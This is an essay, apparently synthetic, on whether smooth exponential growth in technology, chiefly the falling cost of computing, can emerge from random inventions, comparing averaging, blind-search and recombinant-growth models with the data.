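# Can smooth exponential growth in technology come from random, contingent processes?

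## The question and what counts as smooth

Many measures of technology improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, and some have done so for decades. Yet the inventions behind them often look like accidents. How can a series of unpredictable events produce a curve regular enough to extrapolate? Biological evolution is the usual comparison because it also builds on accidents without a plan.

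The price of computing is the most familiar case. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared the cost of a standard amount of calculation on 253 devices, from early calculators to personal computers. It found that the amount of computation a dollar buys had risen by an average of 45 percent a year since 1945, far faster than productivity in any other good or service on record. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that the cost kept falling rapidly in later years, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

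Two of the discoveries behind that trend were made by accident at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. In February 1940 Russell Ohl was testing a silicon crystal with a crack down the middle. According to PBS's *Russell Ohl Accidentally Discovers the Silicon P-N Junction*, the current through the crystal changed when he held it over a bowl of water, then a hot soldering iron, then a lamp. The crack turned out to separate two regions with different impurities. The Computer History Museum's *1940* traces the junction transistor of 1948 to that boundary. The second accident came in early 1955, when the hydrogen in a furnace briefly caught fire and let in water vapor, which left a glassy oxide layer on the silicon inside. According to the Computer History Museum's *1955*, that layer was the most important single factor in making silicon the dominant material for microchips.

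Luck was only part of either story. Ohl had spent years purifying silicon, sometimes against the wishes of his managers, and the chemist Carl Frosch and his technician needed months of deliberate work to turn the fire into a manufacturing method. Still, nobody could have put a cracked crystal or a furnace fire on a schedule. The inventor and futurist Kurzweil (2006) stated the puzzle in about these terms: he could not say which projects would succeed, but he could give the price of computing four years ahead and expect to be right. (His own answer compares inventions to the molecules of a gas.)

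### Exponential growth and log gains

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time. If a measure starts at $y_0$ and grows at rate $g$ a year, then after $t$ years

$$y_t = y_0(1+g)^t, \qquad \log y_t = \log y_0 + t\,\log(1+g).$$

The second equation is a straight line in $t$, so people plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. A rise from 1 to 2 takes up as much height as a rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The change in the logarithm between two dates is called the log gain. Log gains add up, so the gain over a decade is the sum of the ten yearly gains. A rise and the fall that reverses it also have log gains of the same size. In natural logarithms, a doubling is +0.693 and a halving is −0.693, whereas the percentage changes are +100% and −50%.

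Nordhaus quotes all his rates in this logarithmic form. His 45 percent is a yearly log gain of 0.45, or about 57 percent more computation per dollar each year.

A technology that gets ten times better in ten years could improve by 26 percent every year, since 1.26 to the tenth power is about 10. It could also stand still for six years, improve tenfold in the seventh, and stand still for the last three.

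| End of year | Steady 26% a year | One jump in year 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The endpoints are the same, and so is the average rate, because the average log gain per year is $(\log y_{10} - \log y_0)/10$, which depends only on the first and last values. We therefore can't tell from an average of 26 percent a year over a decade whether a technology improved steadily.

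The columns differ in how the total gain is spread over time. Change is smooth here if no single short interval accounts for much of the total log gain, and punctuated if long periods of little change alternate with short periods that account for most of it. Each year accounts for a tenth of the total in the steady column, while a single year accounts for all of it in the other.

Computing itself has both kinds of stretch in it. Measured from 1850 to 2006, Nordhaus's average is about 20 percent a year, a figure that describes almost no part of the period. Until the 1940s the gains were around 3 percent a year, roughly what the whole economy managed. Then the trend broke, most likely around 1944, as electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, and close to nine-tenths of the log gain since 1850 came after the break. The six decades from 1945 look much more even. His slowest decade, the 1970s,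 ran at 22 percent, which is about half of an equal share, and no decade dominates. (The rate was not constant either: 37 percent a year up to 1980 and 64 percent after it. A curve can be smooth while it bends.)

### Resolution, aggregation and the choice of measure

A definition of smooth change must state a time resolution, because the same history can be smooth at one resolution and not at another. Suppose a technology improves tenfold in a single jump each decade for a century, with the year of each jump picked at random. Yearly data would show punctuated change, with all the growth in ten of the hundred years, but data taken only at the end of each decade would fall on a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

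Sparse data can also create jumps that never happened. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* describes how this happens in limestone fossil records. A trait that wanders gradually keeps changing while no rock is forming to record it. If a geologist then assumes the layers on either side of the gap formed one right after the other, all the change during the gap looks like a sudden jump. A trait that stayed the same during the gap shows no jump.

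Aggregation matters as much as resolution. An aggregate sums or averages many separate technologies, and it can change differently from any of them. The research group Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. The fitted trend is 49 percent a year, but the average grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. In Epoch AI's annual figures, chips bought in 2024 delivered 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 delivered 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. About three-quarters of the total gain, measured on a log scale, came between 2024 and 2025.

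The individual chips in those data hardly improve after launch. A given model has fixed specifications and a price that falls slowly or not at all. The average rises because spending shifts from one model to another, so it partly reflects invention and partly reflects what buyers choose. The frontier, meaning the best performance achieved so far, can stay flat while the average climbs. The best value in the data is a Google chip that first appears in the third quarter of 2024, and its figure barely changes from then to the end of 2025, while the average across all purchases more than doubles. (The comparison somewhat favors Google, since Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners and not a market price.)

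The rate of progress also depends on what is measured. One official American price index shows computers getting cheaper by 23 percent a year after inflation from 1969 to 2004, and another shows 31 percent. Nordhaus's own index gives between 50 and 58 percent, depending on the years. Compounded over 35 years, 23 percent is a fall of about 3,000-fold and 50 percent a fall of about 40 million-fold. Nordhaus attributes the gap to the official indexes following the prices of components rather than the cost of getting a task done, and to the many parts of a modern computer that do no computing. Direct tests of performance also disagree. When he compared two sets of benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over eleven months, one showed them improving at 38 percent a year and the other at 24 percent.

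The measured growth rate also depends on which machines one counts. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, an earlier study, put the doubling time at 2.46 years for all graphics processors and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. Estimates over longer periods disagree somewhat less. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found growth since the 1940s fairly consistent across several studies, if one treats two of their units of speed as equivalent.

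These series have different slopes, but all of them could in principle be equally smooth. Some choices of measure, however, also change the shape of the curve. By 2000 a standard benchmark included a calculation from quantum chromodynamics, the physics of quarks, which Nordhaus says nobody testing computers in 1966 would have dreamt of. If the measure were only whether a machine can finish that calculation within a month, decades of steady improvement in speed would appear as a single step from no to yes.

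### Random, chaotic and contingent

People who call invention chaotic, including Kurzweil, usually mean that it is disorderly and hard to predict. This usage conflates three ideas that have different implications for whether a trend can be regular.

A process is random if it could produce any of several outcomes and we can at best state their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* notes that chance is a property of the process and cannot be inferred from the result. A coin showing heads may have landed that way after a toss, or someone may have placed it heads up.

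Chaos in the strict sense involves no chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) describes chaotic systems as deterministic, so a given state always leads to the same future, but so sensitive that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. They are also nonlinear and never settle into a repeating cycle. Its model example is the logistic map, $x_{t+1} = \alpha x_t(1-x_t)$. With $\alpha$ set to 4, starting at 0.200 always gives 0.96 after nine steps, while starting at 0.201 gives 0.45. The values stay between 0 and 1 however long the rule runs, so an overall property of the system is predictable even though the details are not.

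An outcome is contingent if it depended on particular accidents, so a rerun of history could have gone differently. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous by asking what would happen if we replayed the tape of life. The philosopher Beatty, in *Replaying Life's Tape*, points out that Gould described two experiments. In one, the tape restarts from an identical point and diverges by chance. In the other, someone first changes a small detail and the consequences grow, as they do in a chaotic system. *Approaches to Macroevolution* similarly distinguishes chance, where the same start can lead to different outcomes, from history, where different starts lead to different outcomes. It adds that deterministic processes at one level can amount to randomness at another. The furnace fire of 1955 presumably had physical causes, but it was random to anyone forecasting the price of transistors.

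The three do not always occur together. A single coin toss is random, but the share of heads in a million tosses will be close to half in any rerun, so that share is hardly contingent. The same could be true of invention. The fire was an accident, but without it another chemist might still have found the oxide layer a year or two later by a more ordinary route. In that case, the date and the name on the patent were contingent, but the price of computing in 1980 was much less so, or not at all. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) write in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that some long-term trends may be predictable even though contingency makes the future as a whole unknowable. Random events make it impossible to predict the list of inventions, but their total effect may still be predictable, depending on how the events combine.

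### Variation, selection and the pace of change

Evolution shows one way for accidents to combine. Blount and colleagues describe how mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of genes) supply variation, while natural selection and genetic drift determine which variants last. Natural selection is the systematic tendency of better-suited variants to leave more offspring. Genetic drift is the luck of who happens to reproduce, and it can eliminate even a beneficial mutation. Only selection is deterministic, and it gives the accidents a direction. Researchers have applied the same scheme to innovation. *Not by transmission alone* lists three requirements for treating innovation as Darwinian, which are that people invent new things, pass them on, and keep some in preference to others. Inventors can meet these requirements without working blindly, as Ohl did when he worked from a theory about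 impurities.

Variation and selection do not determine the pace of change. Darwin expected it to be gradual, while Niles Eldredge and Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay much the same for long periods and change in short bursts. The same lineage can show both patterns, depending on what one measures. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, a study of weaving in Kra-Dai-speaking communities, found that looms changed in bursts while the communities' basic vocabulary changed gradually.

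There are five views of the smooth technological curve, some of which are compatible. One is that inventions are so numerous and independent that their accidents average out. Another is that blind search, which tries variants and keeps what works, produces exponential growth by itself. A third attributes the regularity to people, who put increasing effort into research and plan to keep the trend going. A fourth is that progress is not smooth and that technology, like evolution, advances in jumps. The most skeptical view is that the long-run curve results from which events people choose to plot and which separate technologies they join into one line.

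## The view that many independent accidents average out

Kurzweil borrows his explanation from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but a gas of trillions of trillions of molecules follows thermodynamic laws very precisely. In the same way, he argues, a vast number of unpredictable projects can add up to a predictable result. Kurzweil (2007) applies this to the price of a transistor, which reflects the work of millions of people at thousands of companies in dozens of countries, through wars and recessions. He says the price curve looks like the output of a tabletop experiment, though one would expect it to be jagged.

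Kurzweil expects the same regularity in biology. He regards technology as a continuation of the evolutionary process that produced humans, and he plots milestones from both on a single chart. On this view, no particular invention matters much to the pace. At a symposium in 2000, he would not say which technology would take over from shrinking transistors, only that there were at least twenty candidates and that any number of them might continue the trend. This argument relies on backups, which differs a little from the averaging in a gas. If twenty candidates each had an independent 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 88 percent.

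In the discussion that followed, printed in Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil was asked why exponential growth would not reach a limit. He gave the example of rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they exhaust their habitat. Technology, he said, draws on two resources that will last much longer. One is order, the tools that each generation leaves to the next. The other is chaos, the disorder in the surroundings that supplies new options. He added that this disorder keeps increasing under the Second Law of Thermodynamics.

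Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, objected that the Second Law applies to isolated systems, which human societies are not. He also credited the idea of exponential progress to the historian Henry Adams, who had explained it by arguing that the more people know, the easier they find the next step. Stent doubted that data about the brain would let anyone build a working replica by the middle of the century. He pointed out that meteorologists still could not make reliable long-term weather forecasts, though the weather seems much simpler than a brain.

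In his reply, also in Partisan Review, Kurzweil conceded that the Second Law was "not terribly relevant" to the coming century, because the world already has plenty of chaos. But he distinguished closed evolution from open evolution. In a computer simulation of evolution, he argued, progress speeds up and then levels off because the simulation contains only so much disorder, while evolution on Earth can draw on everything around it.

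The concession does little to weaken Kurzweil's gas argument, which depends on the number of molecules, not on entropy. Stent's remark about Adams is a bigger problem for the argument, because the cause Adams proposed for accelerating progress has nothing to do with large numbers.

### How independent gains average out

The principle behind the gas argument is the law of large numbers, which states that the average of many independent random quantities tends to settle near its expected value. Suppose that $N$ improvements to a technology arrive in an average year, at random and independently, and that each multiplies performance by some factor. Their log gains then add up. Suppose also that each log gain $X$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $m$, so that small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare. The total for the year, $G$, has

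$$E[G] = Nm, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(G) = N\,E[X^2] = 2Nm^2, \qquad \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}.$$

Half of the variance comes from luck in how many improvements arrive, and half from luck in how large they are. The average size $m$ cancels out, so variation relative to the mean depends only on the average number of improvements per year. With one improvement in an average year, growth typically varies by 141 percent of its mean. With 100 it varies by 14 percent, and with 10,000 by 1.4 percent.

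Computing's average log gain is 0.45 a year, and Kurzweil forecasts four years ahead. With one improvement a year, a four-year forecast based on the trend would typically miss by a factor of about 3.6. With 100 it would miss by about 14 percent, and with 10,000 by about 1 percent. If Kurzweil's forecasts are as good as he says, and averaging is the reason, then at least dozens of independent improvements must contribute every year.

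In Nordhaus's record of computing, growth in the 1970s was about half the average for the period since 1945. With 100 independent improvements a year, growth over a decade should vary by only about 4.5 percent of its mean, so a decade at half speed would essentially never happen. With one a year, it would vary by 45 percent, and a decade like the 1970s would not be unusual. Some of the shortfall may be measurement error, since the index is based on only 253 devices. Still, I doubt that hundreds of independent accidents a year, with the same odds throughout, could have produced this record. Either only a few of them mattered, or many of them slowed down at the same time.

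### Large steps and shared causes

Averaging works only if no single contribution is too large. Suppose that log gains have a heavy tail, so that the chance of one exceeding $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. The smaller the tail exponent $\alpha$, the more common the very large gains. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out what follows for the firms in an economy, and the same arithmetic applies here. The largest of $N$ gains will be roughly the size that one gain in $N$ exceeds, which is $N^{1/\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the total grows in proportion to $N$, so the share of the largest gain is roughly

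$$\frac{N^{1/\alpha}}{N} = N^{-(1-1/\alpha)}.$$

For exponents between 1 and 2, fluctuations in the total shrink at this same rate. At 1.5 they shrink as $N^{-1/3}$, so making growth ten times steadier takes 1,000 times as many improvements instead of 100 times. At 1 they shrink only as $1/\ln N$. The table gives yearly fluctuations relative to their size at 100 improvements a year.

| Improvements a year | Exponential log gains | Tail exponent 1.5 | Tail exponent 1 |
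|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

When the exponent is below 1, averaging fails completely. *Inference with Granular Instruments in Large Panels* (2026) proves that the largest contributions' shares of the total then do not shrink to zero as the number of contributions grows. With an exponent of 0.5, the total is on average only twice its largest term, whether it has a thousand terms or a billion. A technology whose log gains were distributed this way would advance in jumps no matter how many people worked on it.

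Gabaix calculates that if a million equal-sized firms each varied independently by 12 percent a year, national output would vary by only 0.012 percent. The real figure is around 1 percent. Firms are far from equal in size, and the sizes of American firms have a tail exponent close to 1. He finds that changes specific to the 100 largest firms account for about a third of the variation in American output growth. In 2000, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's economic growth.

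Even small contributions fail to average out if they rise and fall together. If any two contributions have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ of them are only as steady as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $N$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and goes no higher. A correlation of just 0.01 means that growth will vary by at least 14 percent of its mean, as it would with 100 independent improvements, even if millions of people contribute. A correlation of 0.1 raises the floor to 45 percent.

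Accidents often share a cause. A recession can cut many research budgets at once, and a single new generation of Nvidia chips drove the jump in Epoch AI's average after mid-2024. Successes can also be correlated over time. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) finds that records in nine fields come in clusters, so their fluctuations do not average out.

It may seem that the unequal value of inventions already rules averaging out, since a few inventions can be worth more than all the rest together. But a distribution can be heavy-tailed in levels and not in logs. Suppose each invention multiplies performance by a factor $V$ of at least 1, and $V$ follows a Pareto distribution, so that $P(V>v)=v^{-\alpha}$. Then

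$$P(\ln V > x) = P(V > e^x) = e^{-\alpha x}.$$

The log gains follow an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$, so they average out well. When $\alpha = 1$, one invention in a thousand improves performance at least a thousandfold, and the average improvement factor is infinite. But the log gain from a thousandfold improvement is 6.9, only about seven times the average log gain. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the largest of $N$ exponential draws is about $\ln N$ times the average, so the largest of 100 log gains supplies about 5 percent of the total.

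The right calculation depends on how inventions combine. If each one multiplies what the others have achieved, we should add up logs, and the accidents can average out. If their values simply add, like the royalties from a collection of patents, we should add up levels, and a few inventions can dominate. The Pareto distribution is compatible with either.

### Parts, discoveries and bottlenecks

Complicated products are one source of the many nearly independent improvements this view requires. An aircraft has a great many parts, and if engineers work on all of them at once, luck with any one part makes little difference to the whole. AI is harder to explain this way, because its model designs are fairly uniform and researchers have made relatively few major advances, yet performance in many areas has improved at a fairly steady rate. The independent improvements may instead come from the chips,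 the code that runs on them, the methods for dividing work among machines, and the many adjustable settings of a training run.

Progress could also be smooth in a technology with few parts if it came from many small discoveries. Engineers might improve a single component repeatedly, and the yearly total would be steady as long as no one improvement was very large. It would help if people tended to find the large improvements early, leaving smaller ones for later. If the average log gain halves, people must make twice as many discoveries to keep growth at the same rate, and the variability of growth then falls by about 30 percent.

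Progress may instead follow a hidden variable, such as how much the people in a field know. If they learn at a steady pace, results will arrive at a steady pace, even in a field where a bottleneck prevents people from working in parallel. Mathematics might be an example. Growth would then be smooth because the results were less accidental than they looked, rather than because many accidents averaged out. This idea is very hard to test, because nobody can easily measure a field's knowledge separately from its results. It also does not explain why people should learn so steadily.

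Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a related argument about AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. When people put great effort into improving something, they write, the research tends to divide into many streams on different subproblems. Some subproblems are complements, meaning that overall progress requires all of them, so a breakthrough on just one has a limited effect. For example, if a program spends a tenth of its time on one operation, making that operation ten times faster speeds up the program by only about 10 percent.

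Other subproblems are substitutes, so progress on one can replace progress on another. Overall progress is the sum of many contributions, which Shah and colleagues expect to be at least partly uncorrelated, and this reduces the variance of the total. They add that researchers try the easiest ideas first, so insights large enough to cause a jump become increasingly hard to find.

The argument about substitutes is the law of large numbers again, with the same limits. "Partly uncorrelated" is compatible with a correlation of 0.1, which still allows large fluctuations. The argument about complements is different, but I think it is weaker than it looks, because bottlenecks can also cause jumps. If every part of a system except one is ready for ten times the performance, the system doesn't improve until someone fixes the last part, and then it improves tenfold at once. Complements keep progress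 smooth only if researchers plan ahead, noticing which part is lagging and working on it before the gap grows.

Shah and colleagues qualify their conclusion. They accept that a large enough paradigm shift could create a new set of subproblems and a very different rate of progress. They also expect AI to improve smoothly relative to computing power, data and research effort, but not necessarily relative to time. If AI systems greatly increased the amount of research, progress could still speed up sharply from one year to the next.

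### Why gains would be proportional

The main weakness of the averaging view is that it explains why growth might be steady but not why it is exponential. The exponential growth in the calculations above comes from the assumption that each improvement multiplies performance. If each improvement instead added a fixed amount, the accidents would average out just as well, but performance would follow a straight line on an ordinary graph. A technology that starts at 100 and gains 10 a year grows by 10 percent in the first year, by 5 percent once it reaches 200, and by 2.5 percent once it reaches 400.

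Something like this may have happened to the American economy. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labor and capital do not explain, grows by additive steps. Their statistical comparison selected the additive model over the exponential one even when they gave the additive model low odds at the start, and productivity data from other countries led to the same conclusion. NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?* reports Philippon's explanation that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge rather than multiply it. An economy's productivity surely depends on far more inventions than the price of computing does, so if averaging were enough to produce exponential growth, we should see it most clearly in productivity.

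Computing has not grown by fixed amounts. If it had, its percentage growth rate would have fallen toward zero, but Nordhaus found that the rate rose after 1980. So some feature of computing must make gains proportional to the level already reached, and productivity as a whole may lack that feature.

Kurzweil does offer a reason. "Innovation is multiplicative, not additive," writes Kurzweil, in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, because innovators try to improve things by multiples and because each generation of technology supplies the tools for the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. They design today's on computers, and automated factories build them. This is close to the cause that Stent credited to Adams. The point about innovators' aims is not very convincing, since people can aim to double something and fail. The point about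 tools is better, but it doesn't get all the way to exponential growth. Suppose that the speed of improvement depends on the level $y$ as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = c\,y^{\varphi}.$$

If tools make no difference to the rate of progress, $\varphi$ is 0 and growth is additive. Above 0, better technology speeds up further progress, but at $\varphi = 0.5$ performance still grows only as the square of time, and above 1 it grows faster than any exponential. Only a value of exactly 1 gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the law of large numbers does not affect $\varphi$. Kurzweil thinks that growth has been faster than exponential, with the time needed to double computing's price-performance falling from three years in the early twentieth century to about one.

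### How far technology resembles a gas

A gas in a sealed, insulated container has a fixed number of molecules and a fixed total energy. Collisions pass the energy around without changing the total. These two quantities, together with the volume, determine the temperature and pressure of the gas at equilibrium, the state in which it eventually settles. If something stirs the gas briefly, it will settle again.

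Technology has no obvious counterpart to a sealed gas's conserved energy or its return to equilibrium. Knowledge is not conserved, since the owner of a design knows just as much after an engineer copies it. No fixed total determines what computing should cost in a given year. Nothing in the averaging model pulls a technology back to its trend, so after a lucky year, performance stays higher than it would have been. Kurzweil also insists that evolution is not a closed system, which makes a sealed gas an odd comparison for it.

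There are also far fewer projects than molecules. Random fluctuations come to about one part in a trillion with $10^{24}$ molecules, but would be a few percent with a few thousand independent projects a year. Growth would still be smooth enough for most purposes.

Stent's example of the weather is a problem for the analogy, although he was talking about brains when he raised it. The atmosphere is a gas with far more molecules than any laboratory sample. Averaging over them gives the air a definite pressure and temperature at each place, but it does not allow anyone to forecast next month's storms, because small differences between large masses of air grow over time. Large numbers remove the effects of accidents only if those accidents stay small and separate. (The climate, meaning the long-run average of the weather, is much more predictable, so the example does not rule out smooth trends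 either.)

Kurzweil's rabbit analogy may be better than his gas analogy. Each birth depends partly on luck, but the number of births is proportional to the number of rabbits, so the population grows exponentially until it runs short of food or space. Averaging over more births makes the growth rate steadier as the population gets larger, but the growth is exponential because rabbits reproduce.

Early luck never averages out in such a population. In a simple model with no deaths, a population that starts with four animals will vary in size by about 50 percent between reruns, even after it reaches the millions. With 100 founders, the variation is 10 percent. The growth rate ends up nearly the same every time, but the date when the population reaches a given size varies. If computing grows in a similar way, a rerun of its history could have the same slope but reach today's prices a few years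 earlier or later.

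## The view that blind search itself produces exponential growth

The averaging view does not explain why improvements should multiply performance. Some models from economics and complexity science offer an explanation in which inventors try things at random and keep whatever works best. These models can produce exponential growth, sometimes from ordinary assumptions about what inventors find, but most need something else to grow exponentially first.

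### The best of many draws

Suppose every attempt at an invention is an independent draw from one fixed probability distribution, and people use only the best design so far. For example, metallurgists might test random alloys and measure the strength of each. An attempt that beats all earlier ones is called a record.

The $n$-th draw is a record if it is the largest of the first $n$. All the draws come from the same distribution, so each of the $n$ is equally likely to be the largest, and the chance that the latest one is a record is $1/n$. The expected number of records after $n$ draws is therefore

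$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n \approx \ln n + 0.577,$$

which is about 5 records in 100 draws, 10 in 10,000 and 14 in a million. This rule holds for any continuous distribution. The shape of the distribution matters only for how much each record improves on the last.

The economist Charles Jones found a compact way to work that out. Let $K$ be the number of draws so far, $Z$ the best of them, and $\bar F(x)$ the chance that a single draw exceeds $x$. All $K$ draws fall below $x$ with probability $(1-\bar F(x))^K$. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, multiplies $K$ by the tail probability at the maximum, $\bar F(Z)$. This product is at least $m$ exactly when $Z$ lies at or below the level that a draw exceeds with probability $m/K$, so

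$$\Pr\left[K\bar F(Z)\ge m\right]=\left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right)^K \to e^{-m}.$$

As $K$ grows, the distribution of $K\bar F(Z)$ approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1, whatever distribution the draws come from. So the frontier is roughly the level that one draw in $K$ would exceed, up to a random factor $\varepsilon$ that has no trend. We can then work out the path of the frontier from the shape of the tail and the path of $K$.

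### Exponentially more draws from a Pareto tail

Samuel Kortum, another economist, was trying to explain why American patenting had stayed roughly flat for decades while the number of researchers rose sharply and productivity kept growing. His answer, in Kortum (1997), *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, was that researchers sample from a Pareto distribution. With $\bar F(x)=x^{-b}$, Jones's theorem gives

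$$KZ^{-b}=\varepsilon, \qquad \ln Z=\frac{\ln K-\ln\varepsilon}{b}.$$

If the number of draws, $K$, grows at rate $g$, then $\ln K$ rises by $g$ a year, and the frontier grows at an average rate of $g/b$.

The Pareto distribution matters because it is the only one for which the percentage gain from a record does not depend on how good the frontier already is. The proof is in an earlier version of the model, Kortum (1994), *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*. When the frontier is at $x$, the chance that a record multiplies it by at least $y$ is $\bar F(xy)/\bar F(x)$. If this chance is the same at every $x$, and the lowest possible quality is set to 1, then $\bar F(xy)=\bar F(x)\bar F(y)$, which only powers of $x$ satisfy. With $b=2$, a quarter of all records at least double the frontier, whether it is at 10 or at 10 million. If the draws come from an exponential distribution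 instead, each record adds the same absolute amount on average, so exponential growth in the number of draws produces only linear growth in the frontier.

Suppose that the number of draws grows by 5 percent a year and $b=2$. About $gK$ new draws arrive each year and each has a chance of about $1/K$ of being a record, so one technology sets $g=0.05$ records a year, or one every 20 years. The mean log gain from a record is $1/b=0.5$, which corresponds to an improvement of 65 percent. Average growth is 2.5 percent a year, but most years bring no growth at all, and the chance of waiting more than 50 years for the next record is 8 percent. The variance formula from the averaging view gives

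$$0.05\times 2\times 0.5^2=0.025,$$

a yearly standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, six times the average growth rate. For an aggregate of 10,000 independent technologies it falls to 0.16 points, and the curve looks smooth. Kortum says as much: the randomness averages out across products. The smoothness therefore still comes from the law of large numbers and fails when technologies share causes. Search adds only the reason why gains are proportional.

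A lucky year permanently raised a technology's performance in the averaging model, whereas a lone technology in this model stalls after a lucky record until the growing number of draws catches up with it, because that record is harder to beat. Since $\ln\varepsilon$ has a fixed spread, a technology with $b=2$ typically stays within a factor of about 1.9 of its trend line, even after many centuries. If independent shocks of 16 points accumulated for one century, it would typically end up a factor of about 5 away.

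The parameters are hard to reconcile with the data. Kortum notes that estimates of $1/b$ from research and productivity statistics are generally below 0.1, so $b$ is above 10. At that level, 5 percent annual growth in research would raise productivity by less than half a percent a year. With these values, industrial research accounts for only 10 to 20 percent of productivity growth in his model.

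Computing fits Kortum's model less well. At $b=2$, Nordhaus's average log gain of 0.45 a year would require the number of draws to more than double every year, growing by a factor of about $10^{23}$ over sixty years. If draws grew by 5 percent a year instead, $b$ would have to be 0.11, and computers would go about 20 years without improving, then typically improve about 8,000-fold with the next record. A computer has many parts whose gains may multiply. Eighteen parts, each improving at 2.5 percent a year, would match the average, but together they would set only about one record a year, and growth would swing by about 150 percent of its mean. To get both the speed and the smoothness from the model, we would need many more parts, each with smaller and more frequent steps.

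### Thin tails and combinations of ideas

Jones was uneasy about assuming a Pareto distribution, since economists usually derive such distributions from growth. He dropped the assumption by taking up an older idea, that inventions are combinations of earlier ones. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) had compared research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get better ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients, there are $2^N$ recipes, and every new ingredient doubles the number.

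Let the quality of a recipe follow an exponential distribution, $\bar F(x)=e^{-\theta x}$, whose tail is much thinner than a Pareto tail. With $K=2^N$,

$$2^N e^{-\theta Z}=\varepsilon, \qquad Z=\frac{N\ln 2-\ln\varepsilon}{\theta}.$$

The best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients, $N$, so if $N$ grows exponentially at rate $g_N$, the frontier does too. Each doubling of the number of draws moves the frontier by only a fixed amount, but the doublings happen increasingly often.

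Unlike in Kortum's model, records also become more frequent and proportionally smaller as ingredients accumulate. There are $g_N N\ln 2$ records a year, and each adds $1/\theta$ on average, a fraction of about $1/(N\ln 2)$ of existing quality. The table shows one technology whose ingredients and quality both grow at 2.5 percent a year.

| Ingredients | Records a year | Average gain per record | Yearly standard deviation of growth |
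|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 | 1.4% | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.14% | 0.26 points |
| 10,000 | 173 | 0.014% | 0.026 points |

With 1,000 ingredients, a single technology grows almost as smoothly as 10,000 of Kortum's technologies put together. This is the strongest argument for the view, because smooth exponential growth no longer depends on adding up many separate technologies.

If each patent marks an improvement on the frontier, Kortum's model predicts a constant flow of patents, while Jones's predicts an exponentially rising one. Kortum's prediction fit the data he had, since American inventors received about 40,000 US patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. But Jones shows that they received 186,000 in 2019, and that the total including foreign inventors was 390,000. Kortum had excluded foreign patents because they mostly result from research done abroad. Jones argues for counting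 them because a country can use ideas from anywhere. In Kortum's model, a rise on that scale would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which did not happen.

Changes in patent law may account for some of the increase, so Jones looked at other measures. Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the legal changes took effect, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes, and the weighted average growth rate was 3.6 percent a year. The number of academic publications has grown 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970, depending on the database. The number of breakthrough patents, which other economists had identified by comparing patent texts with earlier and later ones, grew 3.9 percent a year from 1950 to 2002, or 2.0 percent without computers and electronics.

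This evidence favors Jones over Kortum, but the breakthrough series is too uneven to match either model well. It plunged during the Second World War, barely changed between 1950 and 1980, and then rose about eightfold by 2002, while growth in income per person stayed fairly stable. A rising total could also mean that people are working on more kinds of products. In Kortum's model, doubling the number of technologies would double the number of records without changing any technology's growth rate. Many patents and papers also do not beat the best performance on any measure.

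Jones's result holds for only some thin-tailed distributions. It covers the normal, exponential and several other familiar distributions, although with a normal distribution the frontier grows at only half the rate of the number of ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of quality is normal, the same $2^N$ draws make the growth rate rise exponentially. With a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans and which has an even thinner tail, the frontier grows only linearly. Jones's result therefore still needs a special pairing of draws and tail, though more distributions satisfy this one than the one it replaces. The outcome still depends heavily on whether speed or the logarithm of speed is normally distributed, and nobody has measured the distribution of undiscovered inventions.

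### Designs whose parts affect one another

Kortum and Jones treat a whole design as a single draw, but engineers usually change one part at a time. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) model a product as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing any part also changes the costs of $d-1$ others. At each step the model picks a part at random, draws new costs for it and the parts it affects, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

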